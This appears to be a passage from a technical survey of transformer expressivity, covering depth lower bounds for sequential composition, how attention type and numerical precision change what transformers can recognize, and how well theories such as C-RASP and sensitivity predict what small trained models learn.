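The central step uses the fact that the later players have received the same replies for many versions of the next table in the chain. Their next questions therefore do not depend on which version is real, and neither do the replies they get from players further back. This limits the number of different replies, so at least one combination of replies is compatible with a large set of contents for the remaining tables. The argument then continues with that set.

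After L rounds, the player with the query has received identical replies for many versions of the last table, z_L. The query could still require any of so many entries that two of these versions must differ in at least one of those entries. When the query requires an entry where they differ, the player gives the same answer for both versions, so the answer is wrong for at least one.

### Why the causal mask matters

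Without the causal mask, the same task needs far fewer layers. In an encoder, where all positions can attend to one another, the first layer can copy the query to every position. Each table entry then has its additional argument, so the positions can use the doubling method from k-hop induction. About 2 log₂ L + 1 layers are enough.

Doubling works for k-hop induction despite the causal mask because each position's look-ups depend only on tokens to its left. In sequential composition, the arguments come at the end of the prompt, so earlier positions cannot attend to them and cannot compute the right intermediate results.

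Similar bounds for encoders would be much harder to prove for any task. Chen and colleagues show that encoders can simulate circuits in which each gate's output depends only on how many of its inputs are 1. A proof that 18-layer encoders need size at least n^ε for some task, where ε is any positive number, would therefore imply that three-layer circuits of this kind need at least on the order of n^(1+ε/2) wires. In 2024, no useful lower bound was known even for such circuits with a number of wires proportional to n. The simulation lets the weights differ between positions, as does the bound for causally masked models.

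Sequential composition is also harder than plain k-hop induction. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) notes that the proof depends on the additional arguments and that a similar bound for ordinary chains of look-ups appears to be open. The paper proves its own depth bound, but only for models with restricted attention patterns.

### Extensions in 2026

Some recent language models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which stores a summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the bound to such hybrids. A model with L − 1 ordinary attention layers cannot solve L-step sequential composition at small size, even if 2^(3L²) linear layers follow each of them. For L = 2, one ordinary layer followed by 4,096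 linear ones is not enough, but three ordinary layers are.

The proof adds rounds in which players pass a message of limited length from one to the next along the prompt. For L = 2, the exponent of n is 1/1,024, even smaller than in the original theorem. Ye and colleagues describe the task as theoretical and write that the practical implications still need testing.

*On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) uses a similar communication model for state-space models, which also process a sequence with a fixed-size memory. It shows that a fixed number of layers cannot always carry information through an arbitrarily long chain of functions. According to the paper, this bound does not automatically apply to every multi-step task. Extending it to another task requires showing that the task contains function composition, with the inputs in the same order and without a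 large increase in size.

Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs*, use the same bound to compare transformers with quantum computers. They treat each look-up as finding an entry in a list and construct a more general version of the task. A quantum circuit with depth on the order of log log n, followed by a single AND gate, can compute this version. A causally masked transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute it only if its size grows as a power of n.

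## How numerical precision and the model of attention change the answer

Theorems about the same task can seem to contradict each other because they use different definitions of a transformer. One example is majority, the task of deciding whether a string of bits has more 1s than 0s. Under one common definition, no choice of weights solves majority at every length, but under another, a single head is enough. The definitions differ in how a head combines the values it receives and in which numbers the model rounds.

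Three tasks show what each assumption changes. The subsequence a…b…c depends on token order, majority requires comparing two counts, and parity depends on the exact number of 1s. The models below have a causal mask and, at first, no positional encodings.

### Hard attention with a causal mask

Unique hard attention gives all the weight to a single highest-scoring position. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) shows that transformers with such heads and a strict mask recognize exactly the star-free languages. This result holds even if every head chooses the last position in a tie.

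A language is star-free if we can build it from single letters, the empty string and the empty set using only union, concatenation and complement. The star in the name is the usual symbol for unlimited repetition, which is not among these operations, but complement often makes up for it. The set of all strings, for example, is the complement of the empty set. The strings that contain a…b…c therefore have the star-free description

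(any string) a (any string) b (any string) c (any string)

and every other subsequence test has one too. Repetitions of ab are also star-free, because complement can rule out aa, bb and a wrong first or last letter.

A model with hard attention can detect a…b…c by marking letters one layer at a time, as it can with averaging attention. A hard-attention head copies the value from one position, so the marks do not shrink as the string gets longer.

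Majority and parity are not star-free. Every star-free language has a finite automaton that recognizes it, but majority has none, because the difference between two counts can grow without limit. Parity has one, but its smallest automaton switches between two states with every 1, and the smallest automaton for a star-free language never cycles through several states when it reads the same string repeatedly.

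More precision does not help, because hard attention produces only finitely many different vectors, however long the string is. After one layer with one head, the vector at a position depends only on the letter there and the letter the head attended to, if any. With a two-letter alphabet, there are at most 2 × 3 = 6 different vectors after the first layer, 6 × 7 = 42 after the second, and 42 × 43 = 1,806 after the third.

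Hard attention can also do things that counting cannot. No C-RASP program can test whether the last letter other than e is an a, but one hard-attention head can, by attending to the last position that does not hold an e. Hard attention can also recognize balanced brackets nested at most two deep, which the fixed-precision soft attention of Li and Cotterell cannot do for all input lengths. The hard-attention model first marks every opening bracket directly followed by a closing one, along with that closing bracket. It then checks that the remaining brackets also form neighbouring pairs. In (()()), marking the two inner pairs leaves only the outer pair, so the string is balanced.

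Yang, Chiang and Angluin also proved that without the strict mask, when positions can attend to themselves, the model recognizes only those star-free languages in which doubling a letter never changes the answer. The model can still test for a…b…c but not for a…a, because a single a fails that test and aa passes it.

### Which position wins a tie

When several positions share the highest score, a head could take the first instead of the last. In *Unique Hard Attention*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2025) proved that taking the first makes the model strictly weaker.

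A head that breaks ties by choosing the last position can read the previous token by giving every position the same score. If it chooses the first position instead, position i − 1 would need to outscore all earlier positions, for every i. The scores would have to keep rising along the string, which is impossible with finitely many different vectors.

Attention heads that select the last matching position can find the first one in two steps. The first step marks every match that has another match before it. The second step attends to the only unmarked match.

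When ties go to the first position, the model recognizes exactly the languages that the operator P can define. This is also the class that Li and Cotterell found for soft attention with fixed precision. It includes a…b…c but not the substring ab, majority or parity. For heads that look only at later positions, the tie rule has the opposite effect. In either direction, choosing the nearest of the tied positions gives a model the full star-free class.

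Jerad and colleagues suggest that this could explain why transformers have trouble with the "flip-flop" task, in which the symbol after a "read" instruction must match the symbol after the most recent "write". A model that cannot single out the nearest match will fail to find that write at some input lengths. They also suggest that encodings such as ALiBi, which favour recent tokens, partly make up for this.

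### Two ways to round

Soft attention can compare counts because it averages. If every 0 has the value 1 and every 1 has the value −1, a head with equal weights returns

(number of 0s − number of 1s) / n

which is negative exactly when the 1s are in the majority.

Whether this works at every length depends on which numbers the model rounds. Li and Cotterell round the result of every operation, including the exponentials and the division in the softmax. With this rounding, the order in which the model adds numbers can change the sum. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang keep the two sums in the attention formula exact and round only after dividing one by the other.

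Suppose the only available numbers are multiples of 1/8 and the model always rounds down. For strings of 1,000 bits, the head returns

| Rounding | 501 1s and 499 0s | 499 1s and 501 0s |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.002 | 0.002 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Everywhere except inside attention | −1/8 | 0 |

Rounding at every step turns each attention weight of 1/1,000 into zero, so the two strings give the same result. With exact sums, the result is negative only for the string with more 1s, at any length.

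The exact sums allow the model to recognize every language that C-RASP can define, including majority. It still cannot recognize parity. As the number of 1s increases, a comparison such as "more 1s than 0s" changes from false to true only once, whereas parity changes with every additional 1. C-RASP cannot express parity however deeply the counts are nested.

Real hardware also rounds inside attention, but even in the standard 16-bit format the smallest positive number is about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so a weight of one millionth doesn't round to zero. For majority, assuming exact sums is therefore the better approximation of real hardware at practical lengths, although accumulated rounding errors could hide a very narrow majority.

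### AC⁰ and TC⁰

Many papers let the number of bits grow with log n, which is enough to store a position or a count. They usually compare transformers to Boolean circuits, networks of logic gates with a separate circuit for each input length. AC⁰ is the class of tasks that such circuits can perform with a fixed depth and a number of gates polynomial in n, using only NOT gates and AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1.

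The test for a…b…c is in AC⁰ because a circuit can use one AND gate for each choice of three positions and combine their outputs with an OR gate. For 100 letters, this takes 161,700 AND gates.

Majority and parity are not in AC⁰, but both are in TC⁰. A single majority gate computes majority. For parity, a circuit can use majority gates with some constant inputs to test, for every k, whether there are at least k 1s. The number of 1s is odd if, for some odd k, there are at least k of them but not at least k + 1.

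Kolaitis and Sengupta list the main upper bounds for transformers without a mask. Models with unique hard attention stay within AC⁰ at any precision. Models with soft attention stay within AC⁰ if the precision is fixed, and within TC⁰ if it grows with log n. When the precision grows, a circuit that simulates the model has to average n numbers, which requires majority gates.

These bounds are compatible with the smaller classes above. For example, AC⁰ circuits can detect the substring ab, but soft attention with fixed precision and no positional encodings cannot. The AC⁰ bound also does not contradict the one-head test for majority, because that test relies on exact sums inside attention, which need more bits as the input grows.

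Positional encodings explain part of the gap. According to Yang, Chiang and Angluin, masked hard attention recognizes all regular languages in AC⁰ when the encoding uses sine and cosine waves whose angles are rational fractions of a full turn. The model can then test, for example, whether a string has even length. If the encoding marks the middle position, the model can also check that a string such as #aaa#bbb# has as many a's as b's, because the counts are equal only when the second # is in the middle. The model still cannot compute parity or majority with either encoding.

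Another part of the gap comes from the amount of computation. A layer compares about n² pairs of positions, whereas a circuit in TC⁰ can have n³ gates or more. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) remove this limit in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* by padding the input with a polynomial number of blank tokens. Padded transformers with fixed precision can perform exactly the tasks in AC⁰, and those with growing precision can perform exactly the tasks in TC⁰.

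With padding, transformers can compute the same functions with soft attention as with average-hard attention, which divides the weight equally among the highest-scoring positions. Raising the precision above about log n bits, where n is the input length, does not let them compute more. The width does not matter either, as long as the width times the precision grows at least as fast as log n. The weights may differ between input lengths, but an algorithm with very little memory must be able to construct them.

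### Parity with soft attention

Parity is in TC⁰, but that does not prove that an ordinary transformer can compute it. In 2022, Chiang and Cholak gave a two-layer construction whose positional encoding depends on the input length. Kozachinskiy's *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removed this dependence by adding a third layer. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) gives a four-layer construction that works with or without a causal mask, needs no layer normalization, and has a positional encoding small enough for inputs of practical length.

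One layer is not enough for parity. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* proves this using average sensitivity, which is the number of positions where changing the bit would change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. For a one-layer transformer, average sensitivity is at most √n times a power of log n. For parity it is n, since changing any bit changes the answer. For majority it is about √n, so this argument does not rule out a one-layer solution, and the single averaging head described above does compute majority in one layer.

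Hahn proved in 2020 that, even with several layers of soft attention, changing one token changes any output by at most about 1/n, where n is the length of the string. The proof relies on common assumptions, including a bounded positional encoding and no layer normalization. Changing one bit always reverses parity, so the outputs for "odd" and "even" must get closer together as the string gets longer. According to Kozachinskiy, this small gap partly explains why transformers struggle to learn parity. It also makes layers hard to combine, because a later layer may depend on a clear 0 or 1 from an earlier one.

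### How soft attention can imitate hard attention

With hard attention, changing one token can move all the weight to another position, so the outputs before and after the change can stay far apart. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Strobl and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to do this with softmax. The model can divide its attention scores by a temperature that falls as the input gets longer, or it can use positional encodings that grow with the input length, which makes the scores larger. Van Doornmalen and colleagues used the second method to test order in one layer, with scores that grow with n².

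Suppose one of 1,000 positions has a score of 1 and all the others have a score of 0. The weight on the highest-scoring position depends on the temperature:

| Temperature | Weight on the highest-scoring position |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% |
| 1/10 | 95.7% |
| 1/14 | 99.9% |

If the highest score always exceeds the others by at least 1, the temperature only has to fall in proportion to 1/log n. If this gap narrows as the input grows, the temperature has to fall slightly faster than the gap.

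Soft attention needs a lower temperature when several positions tie for the highest score. To favour the last of them, the model can add j/(2n) to the score of position j. This bonus is at most 1/2, so it cannot override a difference of 1 in the original scores. But the scores of tied neighbouring positions then differ by only 1/(2n), so the temperature has to fall in proportion to 1/n. If the model multiplies the scores by 6n, for example, a head that should return 0 or 1 is off by less than 0.2. The MLP can round this to exactly 0 or 1, which keeps errors from building up over many layers. Soft attention can therefore recognize every star-free language if it has a suitable temperature and positional encoding.

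Yang, Strobl and colleagues also use this method to turn averages into counts, which gives a simple way to compute parity. In the string 1 0 1 1 0, a head with equal weights returns 3/5 at the last position. Write c for the number of 1s, which is 3 here. In the next layer, the last position gives position j the score

3(2cj − j²)

which is highest at j = c. (The query only needs c/n and 1/n, because dividing by a temperature of 1/n supplies the missing factor.) Odd positions have the value 1 and even positions the value 0, so the head finds out whether c is odd:

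| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 15 | 24 | 27 | 24 | 15 |
| Weight | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The output is about 0.91, which the MLP rounds to 1, meaning "odd". Strings without any 1s need a separate check because there is no position 0.

These methods change the model as the input grows. Svete and colleagues prove that soft attention with about log n bits can reproduce average-hard attention exactly if the parameters may depend on the input length. They leave open whether one fixed set of parameters can do the same. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) instead fixes a maximum length in advance. For its constructions, multiplying all queries and keys by a large enough constant makes the soft model produce the same tokens as the hard one, even if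 the soft model rounds everything outside attention.

### Uniform averages and look-ups

In the setting of Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, heads that take uniform averages can replace all other heads, but the model may then need to be exponentially wider. Altabaa and colleagues proved this in October 2026 with a look-up task.

The input is a list of 2ᵐ keys, each with a value of 1 or −1. The keys are all the possible sequences of m plus and minus ones. A final token repeats one of the keys, and the model has to return its value. The theorem has three parts:

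- One softmax head can perform the task with width m + 2.
- Every C-RASP program for the task needs at least 2ᵐ/log₂(2ᵐ + 1) different counts.
- A transformer with D layers, p-bit numbers and only uniform attention needs a width on the order of 2ᵐ/(D(p + m)) or more.

The softmax head compares keys by their dot product, multiplied by ½ ln(3m). For m = 3, every coordinate in which a key differs from the requested one divides its weight by 9. Three keys differ in one coordinate, three in two and one in all three, so their combined weight relative to the matching key is

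3/9 + 3/81 + 1/729 ≈ 0.37

The matching value therefore determines the sign of the output, even if the other seven values are all its opposite. The final token also receives attention, but its value is 0. The combined weight of the other keys stays below 0.4 for every m.

Uniform heads cannot use the requested key to decide where to attend. Their sums over the list are the same for every request, so together they must preserve all 2ᵐ values. Each sum has at most 2^(p+m) possible results, and there are 2^(2ᵐ) possible combinations of values. The model must therefore compute at least 2ᵐ/(p + m) sums across all layers.

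For a model with 32 layers and 16-bit numbers, this gives a required width of about 900 per layer when m = 20, which many real models exceed. When m = 30, the required width is more than 700,000, while a softmax head needs only 32 coordinates. The list has 2ᵐ entries, so the required width grows exponentially with m but roughly linearly with the length of the input. The one-layer bounds for a…b…c and for induction heads grow similarly, but adding a second layer removes those limits. With uniform attention, adding layers only divides the required width among the layers.

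### The three tasks under each assumption

The table shows whether one model can perform each task at every input length. The first five rows assume a causal mask and no positional encodings. In the rows with padding, the weights may depend on the input length.

| Assumption | What the model can recognize | a…b…c | Majority | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique hard attention, last position wins ties | exactly the star-free languages | yes | no | no |
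| Unique hard attention, first position wins ties | exactly the languages of the operator P | yes | no | no |
| Soft attention, rounding everywhere | exactly the languages of the operator P | yes | no | no |
| Soft attention, rounding everywhere except inside attention | exactly the languages of C-RASP | yes | yes | no |
| The same with uniform attention only | the same languages, but some tasks need exponentially more width | yes | yes | no |
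| Soft attention with about log n bits and suitable positional encodings | only tasks in TC⁰ | yes | yes | yes |
| Fixed precision with padding | exactly AC⁰ | yes | no | no |
| About log n bits with padding | exactly TC⁰ | yes | yes | yes |

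## What training finds

If a proof shows that transformers cannot solve a task at every length, training can at best produce a model that is correct up to some length. A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them, as happens with parity. Gradient descent starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the errors on a finite set of examples, and many different weights can fit the same examples.

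### How much a single token matters

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) attributes the difficulty of learning parity to its average sensitivity, which is the number of single-bit changes that would alter the answer, averaged over all inputs.

They don't discuss subsequences, but their definition gives an exact average sensitivity for the pattern 1…0. Only the n + 1 ordered strings lack this pattern. Each has n neighbours, the strings that differ from it in one bit, which gives n(n + 1) pairs. Two ordered strings are neighbours if their 1s begin one position apart. There are n such pairs, each counted twice, so removing them leaves n(n + 1) − 2n = n(n − 1) pairs of neighbours with different answers. Each remaining pair counts for both of its strings, so the average sensitivity is 2n(n − 1)/2ⁿ.

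| Test | 11 bits | 21 bits | 101 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 11 | 21 | 101 |
| Majority | 2.7 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Contains 1…0 | 0.11 | 0.0004 | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |

Longer fixed patterns behave the same way, because the number of n-bit strings that lack a pattern of k symbols grows only in proportion to nᵏ⁻¹, while the total number of n-bit strings doubles with each added bit.

The tiny values come from the uniform distribution. Almost every long random string contains 1…0, so a model that always answered "yes" would almost always be right without learning anything about order. The test is still very sensitive on some strings. In a string of n zeros, for example, changing any bit except the last creates the pattern. A low average sensitivity therefore only means that this obstacle to learning is absent.

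### Narrow minima

Changing one token in a string of length n normally changes a transformer's output by only about 1/n, so a transformer that computes parity has to magnify this small difference. Layer normalization can do this because it divides a vector by the standard deviation of its coordinates, which magnifies small differences when that deviation is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that the average squared magnification, times a constant that depends on the weights, must be at least about the average sensitivity divided by √(n log n). This lower bound does not grow with n for majority, but for parity it grows roughly as √n, so longer strings need larger weights or more magnification.

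Strong magnification makes a model fragile. Hahn and Rofin add a small random vector to the weights and measure the average squared change in the output. For models that answer 1 or −1, they prove that on very long inputs this change is at least

(average sensitivity) / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially with the width. For parity the bound is close to 1, the same change as if every answer had become 0. It holds for arbitrarily small changes to the weights, provided the input is long enough. Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a very narrow valley of the loss, called a sharp minimum. Gradient descent is unlikely to find it, and a model that comes close will still fail on longer strings. For majority and for fixed subsequences, the bound goes to zero.

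In experiments with strings of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. It was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for majority, returning the first bit and averaging the bits. When Hahn and Rofin trained models on the parity of 25 bits, the loss dropped suddenly as sharpness jumped. They discarded runs that did not converge, so these measurements describe only successful training.

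The preference for low sensitivity also affects how a model generalizes from incomplete data. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, labeled by a random function. Across all 1,024 strings, the models' predictions had lower average sensitivity than the original function.

The theorems cover transformers without a causal mask on very long inputs, and they describe the shape of the loss but not how training moves across it. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) shows how far such arguments can be from practice. It proves that a transformer with randomly drawn weights almost surely fails to compute parity on long enough inputs. Almost every such transformer has some input for which changing any single bit leaves the output the same, whereas changing any bit of any input changes its parity. However,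 the same argument applies to returning one fixed bit of the input, and transformers learn to return the first bit reliably at moderate lengths. The argument does not apply to the test for 1…0, because no single change removes the pattern from 1010.

### Tasks that need many tokens at once

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) measures the difficulty of a task by its globality degree. This is the smallest number of positions we have to read to gain some information about the answer, if we already know how often each token occurs in the input. The information can be slight, but it must not shrink faster than a fixed power of 1/n.

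They conjecture that a large transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if this degree stays constant as the input grows. In the running example, suppose the strings have one a, one b and one c in random places and x's everywhere else. If the first letter is a c, the string cannot contain a…b…c. This happens in one string out of n, which is often enough to make the degree 1.

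Parity also has the lowest possible degree, because the number of 1s determines the answer. Under this conjecture, a large enough model with enough training should learn something about parity, whereas under the sensitivity account parity is the standard hard case. The two do not strictly contradict each other, since the conjecture is about doing slightly better than guessing and the sensitivity account is about solving parity exactly. Abbe and colleagues expect training to fail on the parity of a subset of about log n bits, where the total number of 1s helps little.

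Their main example is a version of the graph problem from the section on chains of look-ups, in which the graph is either one cycle of 2n nodes or two cycles of n nodes. The model receives the list of edges and must decide whether two marked nodes are connected. Any n − 1 edges look the same in both cases, so the degree is at least n. With GPT-2-style models of 10 to 85 million parameters, the amount of training needed rose steeply with n. The smallest model failed from n = 7 onwards, even after 100,000 steps of 512 new examples each.

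A similar task without this safeguard looked much easier. On random graphs with 24 nodes and 24 edges, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. But Abbe and colleagues found evidence that it relied on shortcuts, such as how many edges the two nodes had.

Gradient descent provably fails to do noticeably better than guessing on a variant with either one cycle or three, for a model of any size polynomial in n. A transformer whose depth grows with log n can express connectivity, so this is a limit on learning alone. The proof assumes random initial weights, random positional encodings and no causal mask, which makes all positions interchangeable at the start. A causal mask or well-chosen encodings could make some tasks of higher degree learnable.

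### A guarantee for counting programs

A model that learns a task at the training length may still fail on longer inputs. Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers also succeed on longer inputs when simple programs in a restricted form of RASP can perform the task. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this conjecture for an idealized learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*.

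For each n, the learner receives the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It then chooses a transformer whose complexity is close to the minimum among all transformers for inputs of up to n tokens that reproduce these outputs exactly. Complexity increases with the number of layers and heads, the precision, the size of the weights, and the attention between distant positions that depends only on position. It does not include the width.

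The theorem requires the task to have a single solution that works for all lengths. The only positional information this solution may use is a position's place in a repeating cycle, such as odd or even, and which positions are a fixed short distance apart. If such a solution exists, then from some n onwards, the learner's choice is correct on all inputs of up to n tokens, even though it has seen only inputs of up to n/2 tokens.

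The proof works by elimination. The learner never chooses an algorithm more complex than the solution, and only finitely many algorithms fall within that limit. Each incorrect one makes a mistake at some input length and is ruled out once the training inputs reach that length, so eventually only correct algorithms remain.

The guarantee applies to tasks that C-RASP programs can express. Plain C-RASP covers every piecewise testable language, including a…b…c, and the guarantee for these languages holds even for models without positional encodings. An extended version can also test properties of a position, such as whether it is even, and whether the previous position holds an a, so it covers the substring ab and the look-up that an induction head performs. Neither version can express parity or the test for the last letter other than e.

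The guarantee also does not cover copying arbitrary strings or adding long numbers. A transformer with these restrictions on positions can pass only about log n bits from one half of an input to the other, and copying requires much more.

Huang and colleagues tested these predictions on 17 regular languages. They found programs for 13 and proved that none exist for the other four. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 letters generalized to strings of 101 to 150 letters for the 13 languages with programs, but not for the other four. The researchers chose each model's settings by its accuracy on strings of up to 100 letters, so the test measures what training can find with that help rather than what a single run usually finds.

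### How long and how many

The theorem does not give the training length at which the learner starts to succeed. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, by Lin, Bergsträßer and colleagues, examines whether a sufficient length can be computed for C-RASP tasks. Earlier work had shown how to compute one for programs with one layer and, under some restrictions, with two. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* reports that for deeper programs the required length grows faster with model size than any computable function, so no general formula exists.

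The same paper obtains explicit bounds for a weaker class, transformers that round every number. Li and Cotterell showed that such a model corresponds to an automaton that never returns to a state it has left. A single automaton of this kind can compare the trained model with the correct one and move to a special state when they disagree. If the longest path in this automaton has C steps, two models that agree on every string of at most C letters agree on all strings.

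Real training data contain only a sample of the possible strings, and longer strings help more than additional ones. With an alphabet of s letters, each random letter moves the automaton forward with probability at least 1/s, until it reaches a state it cannot leave. In the worst case, only strings with at least C forward moves contain the necessary information. For two letters and C = 15, these make up one in 32,768 strings of length 15, but 57% of strings of length 30. Doubling the length from 15 to 30 therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of almost 19,000.

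Experiments with ordinary training showed the same pattern. The tasks included checking whether every letter of an alphabet had occurred and whether a string had enough alternating blocks. The test strings were five times as long as those in training. For the same total number of training tokens, a few long strings often worked better than many short ones. Harder target functions needed longer training strings and more of them, while the size of the trained model mattered little. The theory gives no realistic numbers for such models because C depends on how many values the number format can represent, which makes it enormous at 32 bits.

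*From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* estimates how many examples a C-RASP program requires when the test strings come from the same distribution as the training strings. Its learner draws random weights until a setting fits all the examples. A model with L layers and width d has on the order of Ld² weights, but a small program can run inside it if about Ld of them have suitable values. These weights keep the program's own coordinates free of interference, and the others can be anything. If each weight has Q possible values, the number of examples needed for an error rate ε is on the order of

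L · d · log Q / ε

A bound based on the total number of weights would contain d² instead of d. The paper's example is a balanced-brackets program with seven operations and nine variables. Drawing random weights until they fit the data would take far too long in practice, so the result covers how much data is enough to identify a solution, but not how quickly gradient descent finds one.

### Seven theories and 19 tasks

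Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared theories of this kind with training results. Besides sensitivity, they considered the star-free languages, AC⁰, TC⁰, C-RASP and two theories about communication, massively parallel computation (MPC) and the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). Under MPC, a task is easy if the machines described earlier can solve it in a fixed number of rounds. Under BAPO, the input is divided at an arbitrary point, and a task is easy if a fixed-size summary of the first part and a fixed number of tokens selected from it are always enough to find the answer.

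Altabaa and colleagues applied each theory's criterion for "hard" or "easy" to 19 tasks and proved many of the missing predictions. They then ran two experiments with transformers trained from scratch.

In the first, models were trained and tested on inputs of the same size n, from 8 to 256. The models had four layers, four heads per layer, a width of 256 and the rotary encoding. Each model saw between 256 and 65,536 different examples, but training always took 2,048 steps.

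The second experiment trained models on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. It covered 27 configurations, combining three model sizes (two, four or eight layers) with nine ways of handling position. Both experiments used five random seeds for each setting.

A model passed if it scored at least 90% on a scale where 0% is the accuracy from always giving the single best answer and 100% is perfect accuracy. For a task with two equally likely answers, this means 95% correct. For brackets and addition, the score was the share of outputs that were completely correct. A task counted as easy if at least one model passed at the largest size. In the second experiment, that model also had to pass at every smaller size.

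| Task | Theories that predict "hard" | Learned at size 256 | Generalized from 32 to 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bits are 1, or any bit is 1 | none | yes | yes |
| Majority | star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | yes | yes |
| Parity | star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, sensitivity | no | no |
| Return the token at a given position | star-free, C-RASP | yes | – |
| The all/any test on two or three given positions | star-free, C-RASP | no | – |
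| Parity of two or three given positions | star-free, C-RASP | no | – |
| The all/any test on two or three fixed positions | none | yes | yes |
| Parity of two or three fixed positions | none | yes | yes |
| Binary addition | star-free, C-RASP, BAPO | no | no |
| One type of bracket, limited nesting | none | yes | no |
| One type of bracket, unlimited nesting | star-free, AC⁰, BAPO | no | yes |
| Two types of bracket, limited nesting | none | yes | no |
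| Two types of bracket, unlimited nesting | star-free, AC⁰, C-RASP, BAPO | no | no |
| One look-up (1-hop induction) | C-RASP | yes | yes |
| Two look-ups, three look-ups (two tasks) | C-RASP | no | no |
| Is a given edge in the graph? | star-free, C-RASP | no | no |
| Are two nodes connected? (directed and undirected) | all except sensitivity | no | no |

The dashes mark tasks whose second version limited which positions could appear in a question, which made that version a different task. The sensitivity theory applies only to the first nine tasks.

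Predictions of "hard" held up better than predictions of "easy". In the first experiment, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions in this matrix were correct, but only 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. In the second, the figures were 27 of 34 and 33 of 68. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since most of them turned out to be hard. Simply answering "hard" every time would have scored 11 out of 19 in the first experiment and 10 out of 16 in the second, as well as several of the theories did:

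| Theory | Correct, first experiment | Correct, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| BAPO | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 |

### Correct predictions for the wrong reason

Four theories correctly predicted that parity would be hard. But three of them describe what a transformer can compute at unlimited length, which doesn't explain why the models could not fit even their eight-bit training examples. Altabaa and colleagues conclude that the main barrier is optimization and that the sensitivity account is probably closest to the real cause.

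Looking up an edge in a graph is a similar case. Models failed when they received feedback only on the final answer. The researchers then placed the question before the list of edges and gave feedback on every edge. Models then learned the task at every size except 128, where the best run reached 87%, and one configuration generalized to size 256. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the results don't show how much each one helped, but they do show that a small transformer can carry out the look-up.

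Training can also fail to find a solution that exists for chains of look-ups. With one look-up, models generalized to size 256 in 5 of the 27 configurations. In the first experiment, models learned two look-ups only at size 8 and did not learn three at any size. These models had four layers, although the doubling construction of Sanford and colleagues needs only three for either task. Sanford and colleagues did train transformers that used extra depth to follow longer chains, so the failure may depend on the training set-up.

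Models could learn the parity of two or three bits when the positions were the same in every example, but on inputs of 64 or more bits, at most one run in 25 succeeded at each length. When the input named the positions, the models failed with every training set size tested. They could learn each step separately, finding a named position or computing the parity of fixed positions.

No way of handling position worked best on every task. Models with sinusoidal encodings generalized when they had to return the token at a given position, and models with relative encodings generalized on a single look-up. For one type of bracket with unlimited nesting, only one of the 27 configurations generalized, and with only one of its five seeds. That configuration had no positional encoding, only an extra token at the start, which is close to the setting in which C-RASP solves the task by counting. The first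 experiment used only the rotary encoding, which may explain why its models failed to learn the same task beyond size 64.

Altabaa and colleagues conclude that no current theory accounts for the whole pattern. Hard attention cannot count, so the star-free, AC⁰ and BAPO theories wrongly predict failure on majority. Plain C-RASP cannot choose where to attend based on content, so it wrongly predicts failure on a single look-up. TC⁰ and MPC have neither problem, but they are too permissive and predict that 17 of the 19 tasks are easy.

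These grades depend on model size and training length, and all the models were small and trained briefly. Accuracy was still improving with more data for binary addition and for the all/any test on given positions, so a longer experiment might move some tasks from "hard" to "easy". The criterion was generous, however, because it required only one successful seed.

None of the 19 tasks is a subsequence test with gaps. In the language experiments described earlier, small transformers learned a…b and generalized to much longer strings, as both C-RASP and the weaker logic predict.

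### Two ways to sort

Training that succeeds completely at one length can still produce different algorithms. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to sort lists of 16 different whole numbers. The models had two layers with one head each and no positional encoding. They read the list and a separator, then wrote the numbers in increasing order, one at a time. One layer is enough for this task if its vectors are wide enough.

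All the models sorted lists of the training length perfectly. When the researchers removed the attention head in the second layer, some models still sorted every list, while the accuracy of the others fell to almost zero. The order of the training data was the same in every run, so the difference came from the random initial weights. By changing the scale of these weights in each layer, the researchers could steer a model towards either solution.

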